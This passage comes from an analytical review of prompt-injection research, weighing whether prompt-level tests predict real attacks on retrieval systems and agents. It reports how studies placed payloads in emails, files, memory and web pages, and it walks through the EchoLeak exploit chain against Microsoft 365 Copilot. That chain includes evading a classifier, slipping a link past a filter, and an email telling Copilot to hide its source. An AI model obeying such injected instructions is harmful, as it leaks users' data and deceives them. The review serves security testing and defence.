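A single poisoned passage reached the model almost every time, but the attack succeeded far less often, probably because the model also had four genuine passages to draw on. The two sets of results come from different teams, so small differences between them mean little, but a fall of 34 points or more is too large to dismiss. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how many of the five passages were poisoned. The success rate rose with the number of poisoned passages and was very high when there were more than three.

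Zou and colleagues checked their generation condition by giving the model the false passage as its only context, which corresponds to a share of 100 per cent. This is a sensible way to discard passages that can't mislead the model even when nothing contradicts them, but it would greatly overestimate the effect of one planted document in a real store.

When the system reads more documents, a planted one is more likely to reach the model because it can rank lower and still be included. But each planted document is then a smaller part of the context. Zou and colleagues planted five passages and found that the attack became less successful as the number of passages read rose above five. A tester who changes this setting should measure again both how often the planted text reaches the model and how often the attack works once it does.

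The share seems to matter less when the payload is an instruction. Chang and colleagues tested 11 open models as plain question-answering systems, with one planted document instructing the model to disregard the rest and answer "Yes". Most of the models obeyed on nearly every query in nearly all collections, despite the genuine documents beside it. An instruction can direct the model to ignore the other passages, whereas a false fact has to compete with their content. Not every model obeys, as the GPT-4o email agent's low rates for the same kind of instruction show.

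Planting more documents can strengthen an attack without changing the delivery rate. In the collection of scientific claims that Sung and colleagues used, one document that repeated the query always reached the top ten. Planting five instead could not raise that rate, but it reduced the share of queries for which the top ten still contained a relevant genuine document from 65 to 55 per cent. They also planted documents for every query at once. In a medical collection, under one of the search methods, a query's own planted documents reached the top ten 80.5 per cent of the time, but at least one planted document did so 96.6 per cent of the time, and on average seven of the ten results were poisoned. A delivery rate that counts only the documents aimed at one query would miss those planted for other queries.

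Agents make the share harder to predict because they can search more than once and in their own words. Zou and colleagues' attack on such an agent succeeded 72, 58 and 52 per cent of the time on their three question sets, compared with 97, 99 and 91 per cent against the simple system. They give only the final rates for the agent, so the drop could come from searches that missed the planted passages, from additional genuine passages, or from the agent's own reasoning. Recording how many poisoned and genuine documents each search returned would help separate these explanations. Testers could also use those counts to decide how many genuine documents to put beside the payload in a prompt-level test.

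## Does it matter where in the prompt the text appears and what surrounds it?

A tester who has the exact emails that a search returned still has to decide how to build the prompt around them, unless the tester copies the agent's real context token for token. The emails could go in a user message or a tool result, after thousands of tokens of earlier work or none, and alongside any reminders the agent's software adds. Most prompt-level tests only approximate the real context, and each difference can change the score.

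### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

Chat models take their input as a list of messages, each labeled with a role that indicates where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defines five roles: system (OpenAI), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model's earlier output) and tool (the output of a program such as a search). The application sets the role of each message.

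When instructions conflict, system messages override developer messages, which override user messages. Tool messages have no authority, so the model should treat an instruction in a retrieved email as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow such instructions. The same goes for quoted text in a user message. If a tester pastes an outsider's email into a user message, the model should ignore the email's instructions if they are in quotation marks, but treat them as the user's own words if they aren't.

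This ordering is called the instruction hierarchy, and developers train models to follow it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state it as a rule about sets of responses. Let R(0) be every possible response, and let A(i) be the responses that the instructions of role *i* allow, counting down from the highest role. Then

R(i) = R(i−1) ∩ A(i) if the two sets overlap; otherwise R(i) = R(i−1)

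The model follows instructions from a lower-priority role only when they don't conflict with instructions from a higher one. To train this behaviour, Guo, Ceron Uribe and their co-workers at OpenAI wrote tasks in which a high-priority message sets a rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model then writes a lower-priority message to try to make the model break the rule, and training rewards the model for keeping it. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent over 16 benchmarks, and its robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent.

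Taken literally, the rule wouldn't protect the employee with the budget email. She asked for a summary, and the outsider's email asks the assistant to send figures as well. One response can do both, so the requests conflict only if hers or the system prompt rules out sending data to strangers. The *Model Spec* is stricter because it gives tool results no authority even when nothing conflicts. Under the looser rule, a single line elsewhere in the context determines whether obeying the email is a failure. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is plain data in one conversation but, in another, implies an instruction to share project details in violation of the system prompt. A tester who shortens the system prompt may remove the line that the attack would violate.

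*When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study of third-party chatbot plugins, directly compared message roles on 11 commercial models. Attacks on the chatbot's use of tools succeeded in 20 to 100 per cent of cases when placed in a user message, depending on the provider, and significantly more often when placed in a more privileged role. Much of the testing of the instruction hierarchy is also prompt-level. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that an earlier test, IHEval, gives models ready-made tool calls and results and never lets them choose a tool.

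### Do models go by the label?

Putting the payload in a tool message is necessary, but it may have less effect than the hierarchy suggests. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer who is speaking mainly from how a text sounds. They wrapped identical web text in the markers for each of five roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activations which marker surrounded the text. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then relabelled real users' messages as tool results. In four open models, the classifier still gave the user role an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent.

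This measure also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and his co-authors kept one malicious command fixed and varied the text around it with 212 templates, some of which attributed the command to the user. Across 1,000 attempts on an agent summarising a web page, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70 per cent when it rated the command most like user text. A template could also make the attack more likely to succeed in other ways, but the relationship held even among templates that all attributed the command to the user.

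In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) could still read a text's role from a model's internal state after changing the text's content and format. This suggests that the model keeps more of the label than Ye and colleagues allow. But even when the role was readable, it did not necessarily govern the model's next action. Editing the internal state reduced attack success only at certain positions, such as on the injected text itself.

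Whichever account is right, a realistic test context needs the attack's original wording as well as the correct role label. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, the attack imitated the target model's reasoning. When a second model rephrased the imitation, keeping the argument but changing the style, the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. A tester who tidies up a payload before inserting it could accidentally make the same change.

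### Fifteen prompts at 29 points in an agent's run

In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the surrounding context changes the effect of fixed attack prompts. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, at low reasoning effort. They started with 38 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, that the model had refused when asked directly. An attacking model then reworded each request over four rounds, using the target's replies as feedback, and found working versions of 15.

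They also built a system of six cooperating agents that analysed an online shop's sales, ran code and searched the web. Four user requests led to 29 model calls, and the team recorded the context of each. They then added each of the 15 prompts to the end of each recorded context and collected the model's responses.

| Role of the added message | Recorded points used | Average success |
|---|---|---|
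| User | All 29 | 57% |
| Assistant (the model itself) | All 29 | 42% |
| Tool | Only those whose last message contained a tool call | 40% |

The first two rows cover the same points, so the gap between them probably reflects the role. The third covers fewer points and is harder to compare. The order of the roles was also unstable. When the team put a bridging message before the prompt to ease the change of subject, success fell from 57 to 40 per cent for user messages and rose for the other two roles, which would put user messages last.

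The team chose the 15 prompts because each had worked once on the bare model, and they report no second run there. Simply running the prompts again may therefore explain much of the fall from 100 to 57 per cent. Prompts that had succeeded in an agent context lost 50 to 80 per cent of their effectiveness when the team reused them in the same context.

The differences between points are better evidence that context matters. The same 15 prompts succeeded 13 per cent of the time (2 prompts) at one point and 87 per cent (13 prompts) at another. Some of this spread must be chance, because even if the true rate were 57 per cent at every point, the rates in 29 samples of 15 would typically range from about 30 to 80 per cent.

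Wicaksono and colleagues also took 15 of the 23 goals that had failed on the bare model and searched for new prompts inside each recorded context. On average, these searches succeeded 46 per cent of the time at points that ended in a tool call and 37 per cent elsewhere. The team overstates these results by calling them "agentic-only" vulnerabilities. Each search had five rounds instead of four, and each goal was tried in 29 contexts, so the attacker had up to 145 attempts at a goal that had failed after only four on the bare model. The averages are stronger evidence, since each search used a single context. But without a second search on the bare model, it is unclear how many of the 15 goals would have failed again.

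The "agentic" condition in *Mind the Gap* was itself a prompt-level test, although the paper presents its results as a case against testing models alone. The team replayed recorded contexts with a message added, and a judge model rated the reply. They never ran the agents with the attack in their context. The experiment compares an almost empty context with rich ones. Its results are a good reason to use recorded contexts in prompt-level tests, but they provide little evidence about whether such a test would match a live system.

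*Mind the Gap* is also limited by its use of harmful requests, because a model should refuse to help with a crime no matter who asks. An injected instruction usually asks for something ordinary, such as sending an email, which is wrong only because an outsider asked for it. The role of the message ought to matter more for requests of that kind, but the paper didn't test them.

### One model, two channels

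Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, did run the agents, in a small simulated system, and found a much starker difference. Each payload told the agent to send a report to an attacker's address and contained a unique code, the canary. Wang's software then tracked the code through four stages:

- exposed, when the code appears in a tool result;
- persisted, when the agent copies it into a summary that it saves to memory;
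- relayed, when a second agent reads it from memory;
- executed, when it appears in an outgoing message.

Not every scenario included the two middle stages. The table gives the number of runs without defences that reached the last one.

| Route of the payload | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted in memory before the run | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 40 |
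| Returned by a web or database tool | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 40 |
| Returned by a web tool, then passed to a second agent through memory | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 40 |

DeepSeek resisted the memory attack in every run and failed against the web tool in every run, so a tester who tried only one of them would have recorded either a perfect score or total failure. The samples are small, but chance can't explain the gap. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for attack success are roughly 0 to 14 per cent for the memory attack and 68 to 100 per cent for the web tool. These intervals overstate how much Wang tested, because the models ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes them choose the likeliest next word. Repeated runs of one scenario are therefore nearly identical, and the 24 memory runs show that the result is repeatable, but not that it holds for 24 different memories.

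Wang suggests that DeepSeek gives less weight to stored memories than to live tool results, but the third row of the table makes this doubtful. In that scenario, the second agent read the payload from memory with the same tool as in the first row, and DeepSeek followed it every time. The message role can't explain the difference either, because the payload reached the model as a tool result in all three scenarios.

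The wording or the surrounding material probably mattered more. In every scenario the agent summarises a document and emails the result, but the tools it calls and the material around the payload differ. Wang does not state whether the payloads had identical wording. The result shows that a score from one scenario can be useless for another, but finding out why would require testing the same text in both channels.

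The scoring could also wrongly count an agent as having carried out the attack if it quoted the code while warning about it. Wang inspected 22 compromised runs and found no such case, but the results by scenario include 49 successes, so the inspection did not cover them all.

Wang also tried three defences, separately and together. On GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, none of them stopped a single attack in the two web scenarios, with eight runs per combination. Wang attributes this to each defence guarding a channel the attack didn't use. That explanation clearly fits a detector that scanned the agent's outgoing queries while the payload arrived in incoming results. It also fits a filter on memory writes, because the payload was already in memory when the run began.

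The explanation is weaker in other cases. The same filter failed in the third scenario, where the agent itself wrote the payload to memory. According to Wang, the third defence put markers around untrusted text, including tool results, so it did cover the channel in use. Some of these defences may simply not have worked. Either way, a developer who inserts payloads through only one channel in a prompt-level test can't learn whether a defence works on the others.

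### Which file, and where in it

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the experiment needed to follow up Wang's result. They put the same payload in different places, ran live agents on 30 long tasks, and counted only the runs in which the agent read the payload. The table shows how often a coding agent on GPT-5.4 followed the payload in the two most successful of the seven attacks.

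| File containing the payload | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| README (the project's introduction) | 86% | 79% |
| TODO (its list of open tasks) | 61% | 59% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% |

Across all seven attacks, the agent followed the payload 2.6 times as often in the first two kinds of file as in the last two. The team calls this a "trust region effect". Another possible explanation is that the model responds to how well an instruction fits its surroundings, since setup instructions are normal in a README and strange in a table of data. The user's request may also have contributed, because every coding task began by asking the agent to get to know the project and skim its documentation.

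*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested that kind of pointer on a simulated professional network. When the user's request directed the agent to a particular place on the site, the success rate of payloads in a profile's "About" section rose from 52 to 59 per cent, while the rate for other sections changed little. The effect is small, but it means a tester can alter the score by rewording a harmless request.

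Position within a document matters for some tasks. Guo, Liu and colleagues found that moving the payload from the start of a text to the end raised its success rate from 39.5 to 51.2 per cent for GPT-4o on office and banking tasks, but only from 12.6 to 13.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 on coding. *LongPIBench* (2026), a test with long documents, found a rise from 53 to 87 per cent in code review. The relevant position is the one in the text the model receives, which can differ from the position on the page. In one of Wang's experiments, software that extracted text from a PDF put an invisible payload ahead of the abstract.

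Injected text that appears later can fail more often because the agent never reads it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* reports that this was the main reason later payloads failed. Guo, Liu and colleagues excluded such runs, and when they tested a set of everyday office tasks with the applications read in all 24 possible orders, the attack success rate hardly changed. A tester who lowered a prompt-level score because agents missed late payloads would be mistaking a delivery failure for resistance by the model.

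### How much else the model is reading

The evidence that length alone protects a model is weak. Wicaksono and colleagues found no linear relationship between the length of a recorded context and attack success, though their contexts ran only from 2,000 to 5,500 tokens. Guo, Liu and colleagues found that longer files were slightly harder to attack, but the trend was not statistically significant. They also found that agents were easier to attack during shorter tasks, but those tasks differed from longer ones in more than length, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

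*MINE* (2026) describes a better design. It takes 694 short question-answering tests and expands the text before and after the answer until the contexts average about 4,000 words, so each long test has a short version with the same question and answer. Lengthening the context still makes a payload of fixed length a smaller part of it, so the two effects can't be separated. The b3 benchmark's second level of defence is less informative on this point because it also changes the system prompt.

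The content of the surrounding text may matter more than its length. Dhouib and colleagues point out that tool results often contain instructions the agent ought to follow, such as a request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. One of their benchmarks, AgentDyn, puts payloads into third-party content that may also include legitimate instructions. Gemma 4 12B, which had already done far worse in AgentDojo than in *InjecAgent*, did worse still in AgentDyn, where 53.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. The tasks differ in other ways, but an agent that has to follow some of the instructions in tool results can't protect itself by ignoring them all. A test that removed all the legitimate instructions would make ignoring every instruction look like a safe defence.

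The agent's software also adds text, and some programs repeat the user's request after every tool result. In the same experiments, repeating the request cut attack success on Nemotron 3 Nano from 26.7 to 7.0 per cent in *InjecAgent* and from 11.7 to 6.3 per cent in AgentDojo. For Gemma in AgentDyn, the rate rose slightly, from 53.4 to 56.1 per cent. Leaving this reminder out of a reconstructed context could therefore almost quadruple the measured attack success rate for one model and barely change it for another.

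### Whether the request fits the scene

The same payload can be suspicious in one conversation and ordinary in another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells the reader to send the completed report to an address. That sentence is part of the content if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The sender also matters, because a request for confidential details may be routine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger.

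They sort attacks along nine such dimensions and apply the scheme to nine benchmarks. AgentDojo, for instance, does not specify whether the injected content comes from a source the system trusts. Across all nine benchmarks, 13 per cent of the possible pairs of categories never occur. Some payloads act only under a certain condition, such as the user asking to pay an invoice. A tester who writes a context in which the user asks for a summary instead will record no attack, even if the payload would work when its condition is met.

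The effect of framing varies by model. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested documents meant to make an assistant save a false memory, with 40 runs for each combination of model, framing and memory label. GPT-4o never saved the memory when the document was framed as a compliance memo and always did when it was framed as a technical specification. GPT-5.1 saved it 47.5 per cent of the time from the memo and never from the specification. Gemini 2.5 Pro saved it at least 92.5 per cent of the time under every framing. A test using only the memo would therefore rank the two GPT models in the opposite order from a test using only the specification.

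Familiar wording can also make a model seem more resistant than it is. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that ignores a command because it recognises tool output as data from one that refuses because it has seen similar attacks in training. A standard payload rarely succeeds against either, but only the first is likely to resist a new one. In office and banking tasks run by Guo, Liu and colleagues, three standard attack templates never succeeded against GPT-5.4. Text placed in the same positions, but written by an attacking model they had trained only against GPT-4o, succeeded in 33.3 per cent of 30 test contexts.

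GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected 33 per cent of the payloads that it read but did not carry out, and did not comment on the rest. GPT-4o rejected fewer than 1 per cent. A rejection shows that the model noticed something wrong. When the model says nothing, it may have recognised the text as data, or the payload may have been too irrelevant to the task to attract a response. A prompt-level test should record rejections and silence separately, because a model that says nothing about one payload could comply with a more plausible one.

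### When the scene looks like a test

Written-out contexts often contain signs that nobody real is involved, such as a company with a placeholder name, a mailbox with only three messages, or a set of tools limited to those the attack needs. Wang's payloads included instructions to send reports to an address at "attacker.com". A model that picks up on such signs may be more careful than it would be in use, because the scene resembles a safety test, or more compliant, because no real person seems to be at risk.

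Neither Wicaksono and colleagues nor Wang checked for this, so some of the differences they attribute to context or channel could come from how artificial each scene looked. A tester can check part of this with little effort by replacing only the giveaway names and addresses with realistic ones. If the score changes, the original context was a poor stand-in, whatever the reason. Where the model's reasoning is visible, the tester can also search it for remarks about being tested, though finding none proves little because a model can react to a cue without mentioning it.

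Simulated full runs share this weakness, because an invented mailbox looks no more real when an agent searches it than when a tester pastes its contents into the prompt. Recorded contexts from real use are better in this respect, because the payload is their only artificial part.

### What a prompt has to reproduce

For its score to carry over to a real attack, a prompt-level test needs to match the following parts of the context:

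- the role of every message, the name of the tool that returned the payload, and any markers that the agent's software puts around tool results;
- the complete system prompt, the tool definitions in their usual place, and any reminders the software adds during the run;
- the user's request in realistic words, including any hint about where to look and any permission to follow instructions found there;
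- the payload as the model would receive it after search, text extraction or memory software has processed it, in the same file and at the same position;
- the genuine material around the payload, including legitimate instructions and anything that contradicts the attacker;
- the earlier steps of the run, preferably written by the model under test;
- the facts on which the payload depends, such as who sent it and whether its condition is met;
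- names, addresses and amounts of data that would not look out of place in real use.

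## Does a hijacked response lead to real harm?

A prompt-level test shows only the model's reply, even when the prompt copies the real context exactly. If the email assistant responds to the budget request by calling the send-mail tool, the test records a hijack, and the tester has to assume that the figures then leave the company. But the agent may fail to finish the task, or something outside the model may block the action.

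### Trying and succeeding

Liao and colleagues tested computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard, and measured both attempted and successful attacks. They combined nine ordinary tasks, such as installing a package by following a forum post, with 24 attacks, such as deleting a system folder or sending a private file to a stranger. Two wordings of each task and two of each attack made 864 tests. In the main trials, the agent started at the poisoned page. GPT-4o judged from the record of the run whether the agent attempted the attack, and a script checked the virtual computer to determine whether the attack succeeded. The attempt rate is the closer of the two measures to a prompt-level score.

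How often an attempted attack succeeds depends heavily on the type of attack. On the file-sharing site, an agent running on GPT-4o tried to delete or alter files in 94 per cent of tests and succeeded in 91 per cent. It tried to steal files in 73 per cent and never succeeded. Deleting a folder takes one command, while stealing a file means opening it, copying the contents and posting them somewhere else. On the chat service, where posting is easier, the agent tried to steal files in every test and succeeded in 30 per cent. Some of these failures probably occurred because the test limited agents to ten steps in total.

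Differences in ability can also change which model looks safer. The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to carry out the attack in 74 per cent of tests and succeeded in 31 per cent. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in 64 per cent and succeeded in 43 per cent. A tester who counted only attempts would have rated the newer model safer, even though it completed the attack more often.

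### Starting at the poisoned page or from the user's request

Liao and colleagues then tested the agents on 50 high-risk tasks, starting from the user's request so that the agents had to find the page themselves. One of the agents, OpenAI's Operator, asks the user to confirm critical actions and separately checks for injected instructions. An attack on Operator counts as failed if it triggers the injection check or if Operator asks for confirmation while carrying it out. In the version "without checks", the user approves everything.

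| Agent | Success when placed at the poisoned page | Success from the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% |
| Operator without checks | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The 50 tasks were the ones on which attacks had succeeded most often in the placed test, so some of that success was luck that a fresh run would not repeat. The placed test also counts an attack as successful if it works in any of three runs. For the full runs, the paper lists one outcome per task and doesn't state how many times the agents tried each task. If they tried once, each attack had three chances to succeed in the placed test but only one in the full runs.

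A score that counts any attack that worked in at least one of three runs can be up to three times the single-run rate. A score of 94 per cent could therefore mean a single-run rate of 31 to 94 per cent, and a score of 100 per cent could mean 33 to 100. The full-run results of 42 and 50 per cent fall inside those ranges. For Operator with its checks, the range is 15 to 46 per cent, and the full-run result of 10 per cent is below it. Over all 864 tests, the published counts imply a single-run rate of 32 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with the headline 43, and 2.9 per cent for Operator, compared with 7.6.

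Counting is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Liao and colleagues inspected the full runs by hand and found other causes:

| Outcome of the full run | Operator | Operator without checks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reached the poisoned page | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Ignored the injected text | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| Tried the attack but did not finish | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Triggered the injection check | 30 | 0 | 0 |
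| Triggered a permission request | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed the attack | 5 | 21 | 25 |

They attribute the gap largely to the agents' limited abilities. That explanation fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where navigation and unfinished attacks account for 22 of the 25 failures, but not Operator, whose checks account for 33 of its 45 failures. Without those checks, Operator's most common failure was ignoring the injected text.

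Adjusting the placed score only for how often the agent reached the page would not have predicted the full-run result either. Operator without checks reached the page in 39 of 50 runs (78 per cent). Multiplying that by its placed score of 94 per cent gives 73 per cent, far above the observed 42 per cent. The same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 70 per cent, against an observed 50 per cent.

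### What changes as agents become more capable

Liao and colleagues also ran newer models on these tasks, starting from the user's request. Their counts let us separate delivery, hijack and completion, if a hijack means the agent either completed the attack or said it would follow the injected instruction but did not complete it.

| Model | Reached the page | Hijacked, having reached it | Completed, having been hijacked | Overall |
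|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 | 24 of 30 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was about as easy to hijack as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 89 and 91 per cent, yet attacks on it succeeded far more often because it found the page and finished what it started. A prompt-level test would have shown almost no change between the two. (The 83 per cent covers 46 tasks. Depending on how the other four would have gone, the figure for all 50 would be between 76 and 84 per cent.)

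Claude Opus 4.6 was as capable of finding the page and completing the attack, but in half of the runs it recognised the injection and kept to the user's task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same overall score, but navigation failures had lowered its score, so better navigation would have made it more dangerous. Opus 4.6 had no navigation failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a reported success rate of 60 per cent, but it doesn't fit neatly into the table because ten of its runs stopped and its listed outcomes add up to only 47.

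Those rates are for the most dangerous tasks rather than typical ones. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew 50 tasks at random from the forum part of the same benchmark and reused its fixed attack wording. They also compared that wording with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts per task and learned from its failures.

| Model | Fixed wording | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
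| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 28% |

With the fixed wording, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 16 per cent of the time here and 50 per cent of the time on the high-risk tasks. Xiong and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent also completes the user's task, but this probably explains little of the difference, since most successful attacks in their experiments left that task intact. The choice of tasks is a more likely cause. Under the adaptive attacks, the agents finished the user's task in 94 to 98 per cent of cases, so very few of the remaining attacks can have failed because the agent was lost or confused. At least in this environment, these models' resistance to the injected text seems to be the main thing that prevents harm once the text is delivered.

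That resistance may not carry over to other software. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser, and none of 140 succeeded. On a coding-agent benchmark, hand-written attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time. Saban attributes this to developers having hardened models for the browser, which attackers target most. Results for Opus 4.6 point in the opposite direction. According to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt on a desktop agent without safeguards succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The attacks differed, so both findings can be right, but developers can't use either to predict how a model will do in one environment from its results in another.

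The Decoder reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8.

### Clicking the button and doing the damage

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) includes two still newer models. It ran web agents on nine simulated websites, including a shop, a travel site and a messaging service. Four of its five attack types put malicious content into the page, as ordinary text, a pop-up, a warning banner or an advertisement. These attacks can have two stages. A button or link leads the agent to another page, where more text urges it to finish the job.

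The study counts a click on that button or link as engagement. It counts an attack as successful only if the malicious change is still in place on the website when the run ends, so an attack fails if the agent changes an account setting and then changes it back. This rule suits settings better than messages, since somebody may read a message before the agent deletes it.

The fifth attack type is direct prompt injection, which here means that the attacker adds the payload to the end of the user's instruction. The agent still runs on the live website, and the same check determines success.

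| Model | Clicked the pop-up | Pop-up attack succeeded | Direct attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.2% | 8.0% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 63.1% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4% | 0.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 39.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked pop-ups more often than GLM-5V-Turbo, but attacks on GLM-5V-Turbo succeeded nearly three times as often. A test that measured only clicks would have wrongly ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the more vulnerable model. The rates don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped because it detected signs of an attack on the next page or tried to complete the attack and failed. The attacker also adapted its pop-ups to each model, so the models were not all shown the same ones.

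The engagement rate isn't a reliable upper bound on the success rate either. When the payload was ordinary page text, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never engaged with it by this measure, yet 2.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded. An agent can evidently cause the harm without clicking the link the testers were monitoring.

The four webpage attacks almost never worked on the two newest models, succeeding at most 0.5 per cent of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Direct attacks still worked about a third of the time or more. (For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the paper gives 39.8 per cent in its table and 32.9 per cent in its text.) Huang and colleagues interpret this as a remaining vulnerability, which is true if an attacker can edit the user's request. But a model that receives the payload as part of that request has little reason to think the user didn't write it.

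The contrast also shows that the crudest kind of prompt-level test can mislead. Pasting a payload into the user message to find out how GPT-6.1 Sol handles poisoned webpages could give a rate of around 30 per cent when the true rate is close to zero. The direct attacks ran to completion, so the error would come from putting the payload in the user message instead of a webpage, not from stopping early.

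### Barriers outside the model

In a deployed product, other software usually handles the model's output before it has any effect. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that this software can play a crucial role, for example by restricting what an agent may do at each step, but their benchmark leaves it out.

A permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action, is useful only if the user reads it. Liao and colleagues tested 50 tasks with a user who always stops a flagged attack and with one who approves everything. Attacks succeeded in full runs 10 per cent of the time with the first user and 42 per cent with the second. Most real users presumably fall in between. The permission prompts stopped only three of the attacks, while the separate injection check stopped 30.

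Filters try to detect malicious text before the model reads it or malicious actions after the model proposes them. Anthropic has published success rates for browser attacks on its models with and without its safeguards:

| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

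The old safeguards barely changed the result for Opus 4.5, and the improved ones cut it by more than four fifths. A prompt-level test of the model alone would have given the same score before and after the safeguards were improved. Haiku does slightly better than Sonnet without safeguards and slightly worse with either set, but these differences are half a percentage point or less and could be chance.

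The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and each of these rates is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, so it understates the chance that at least one succeeds. VentureBeat describes desktop tests of Opus 4.6 in which attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

Filters can also fail on attacks that look different from the ones they were built for. PromptGuard 2 stopped nearly all of *InjecAgent*'s forceful attacks on Nemotron, but it flagged none of the 50 poisoned pages that Liao and colleagues gave it. The best other detector they tried, GPT-4o looking at screenshots, caught 30 per cent.

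An argument check examines the details of a tool call before the tool runs. The employee's company could let the assistant send mail only to addresses in the staff directory. The assistant might still obey the outsider's email and request the call, so the hijack rate would stay the same, but the program would refuse the outside address and the completion rate for that attack would fall to zero. The check wouldn't help if the attacker wanted the figures sent to a colleague whose account the attacker already controlled.

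Limits on outgoing links serve a similar purpose for agents that can't send messages but can leak data through a web address in an answer. Software can remove these links from the answer or refuse to load anything from unapproved sites.

### What EchoLeak had to get past

Microsoft 365 Copilot had several of these barriers when Aim Security found a way to steal data from it with one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how each one failed.

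1. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The researchers worded the email as advice to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. It did not recognise one of the less common ways of writing a link.
3. The researchers had Copilot write the address as an image, so that the browser would load it without a click. The browser accepted images only from a list of approved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on that list would fetch other addresses on request.
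4. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which could have alerted the user. The email told its reader never to refer to it, and Copilot complied.

The email also had to turn up in a search, so the researchers divided it into sections on different workplace subjects. An earlier version of the attack used a SharePoint service and worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Using the Teams service instead removed this last need for the victim to act. Reddy and Gujral date the discovery to January 2025 and Microsoft's full fix to May.

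A prompt-level test could have shown that the model would follow the email and write private data into a link, but not whether Copilot's software would then make the link harmless. If the scoring function counted any link containing the data as a successful attack, it would have included many that the software would have neutralized. If it counted only links to unfamiliar sites, it would have missed the version that worked, because that link used a Microsoft address.

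EchoLeak also shows why an average completion rate can be misleading for this kind of barrier. A link filter follows fixed rules, so it either catches a given form of link every time or misses it every time. A tester who tried a hundred ordinary links might have seen the filter remove them all and recorded a completion rate of zero. But for the one form that the filter missed, completion was close to certain until Microsoft changed the software. An attacker needs only one such form and can keep searching until they find it.

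### Is a single-step score a lower bound?

Bazinska and colleagues claim a "lower bound on system security" for single-step tests, but they don't formally define the phrase, and it could mean several things.

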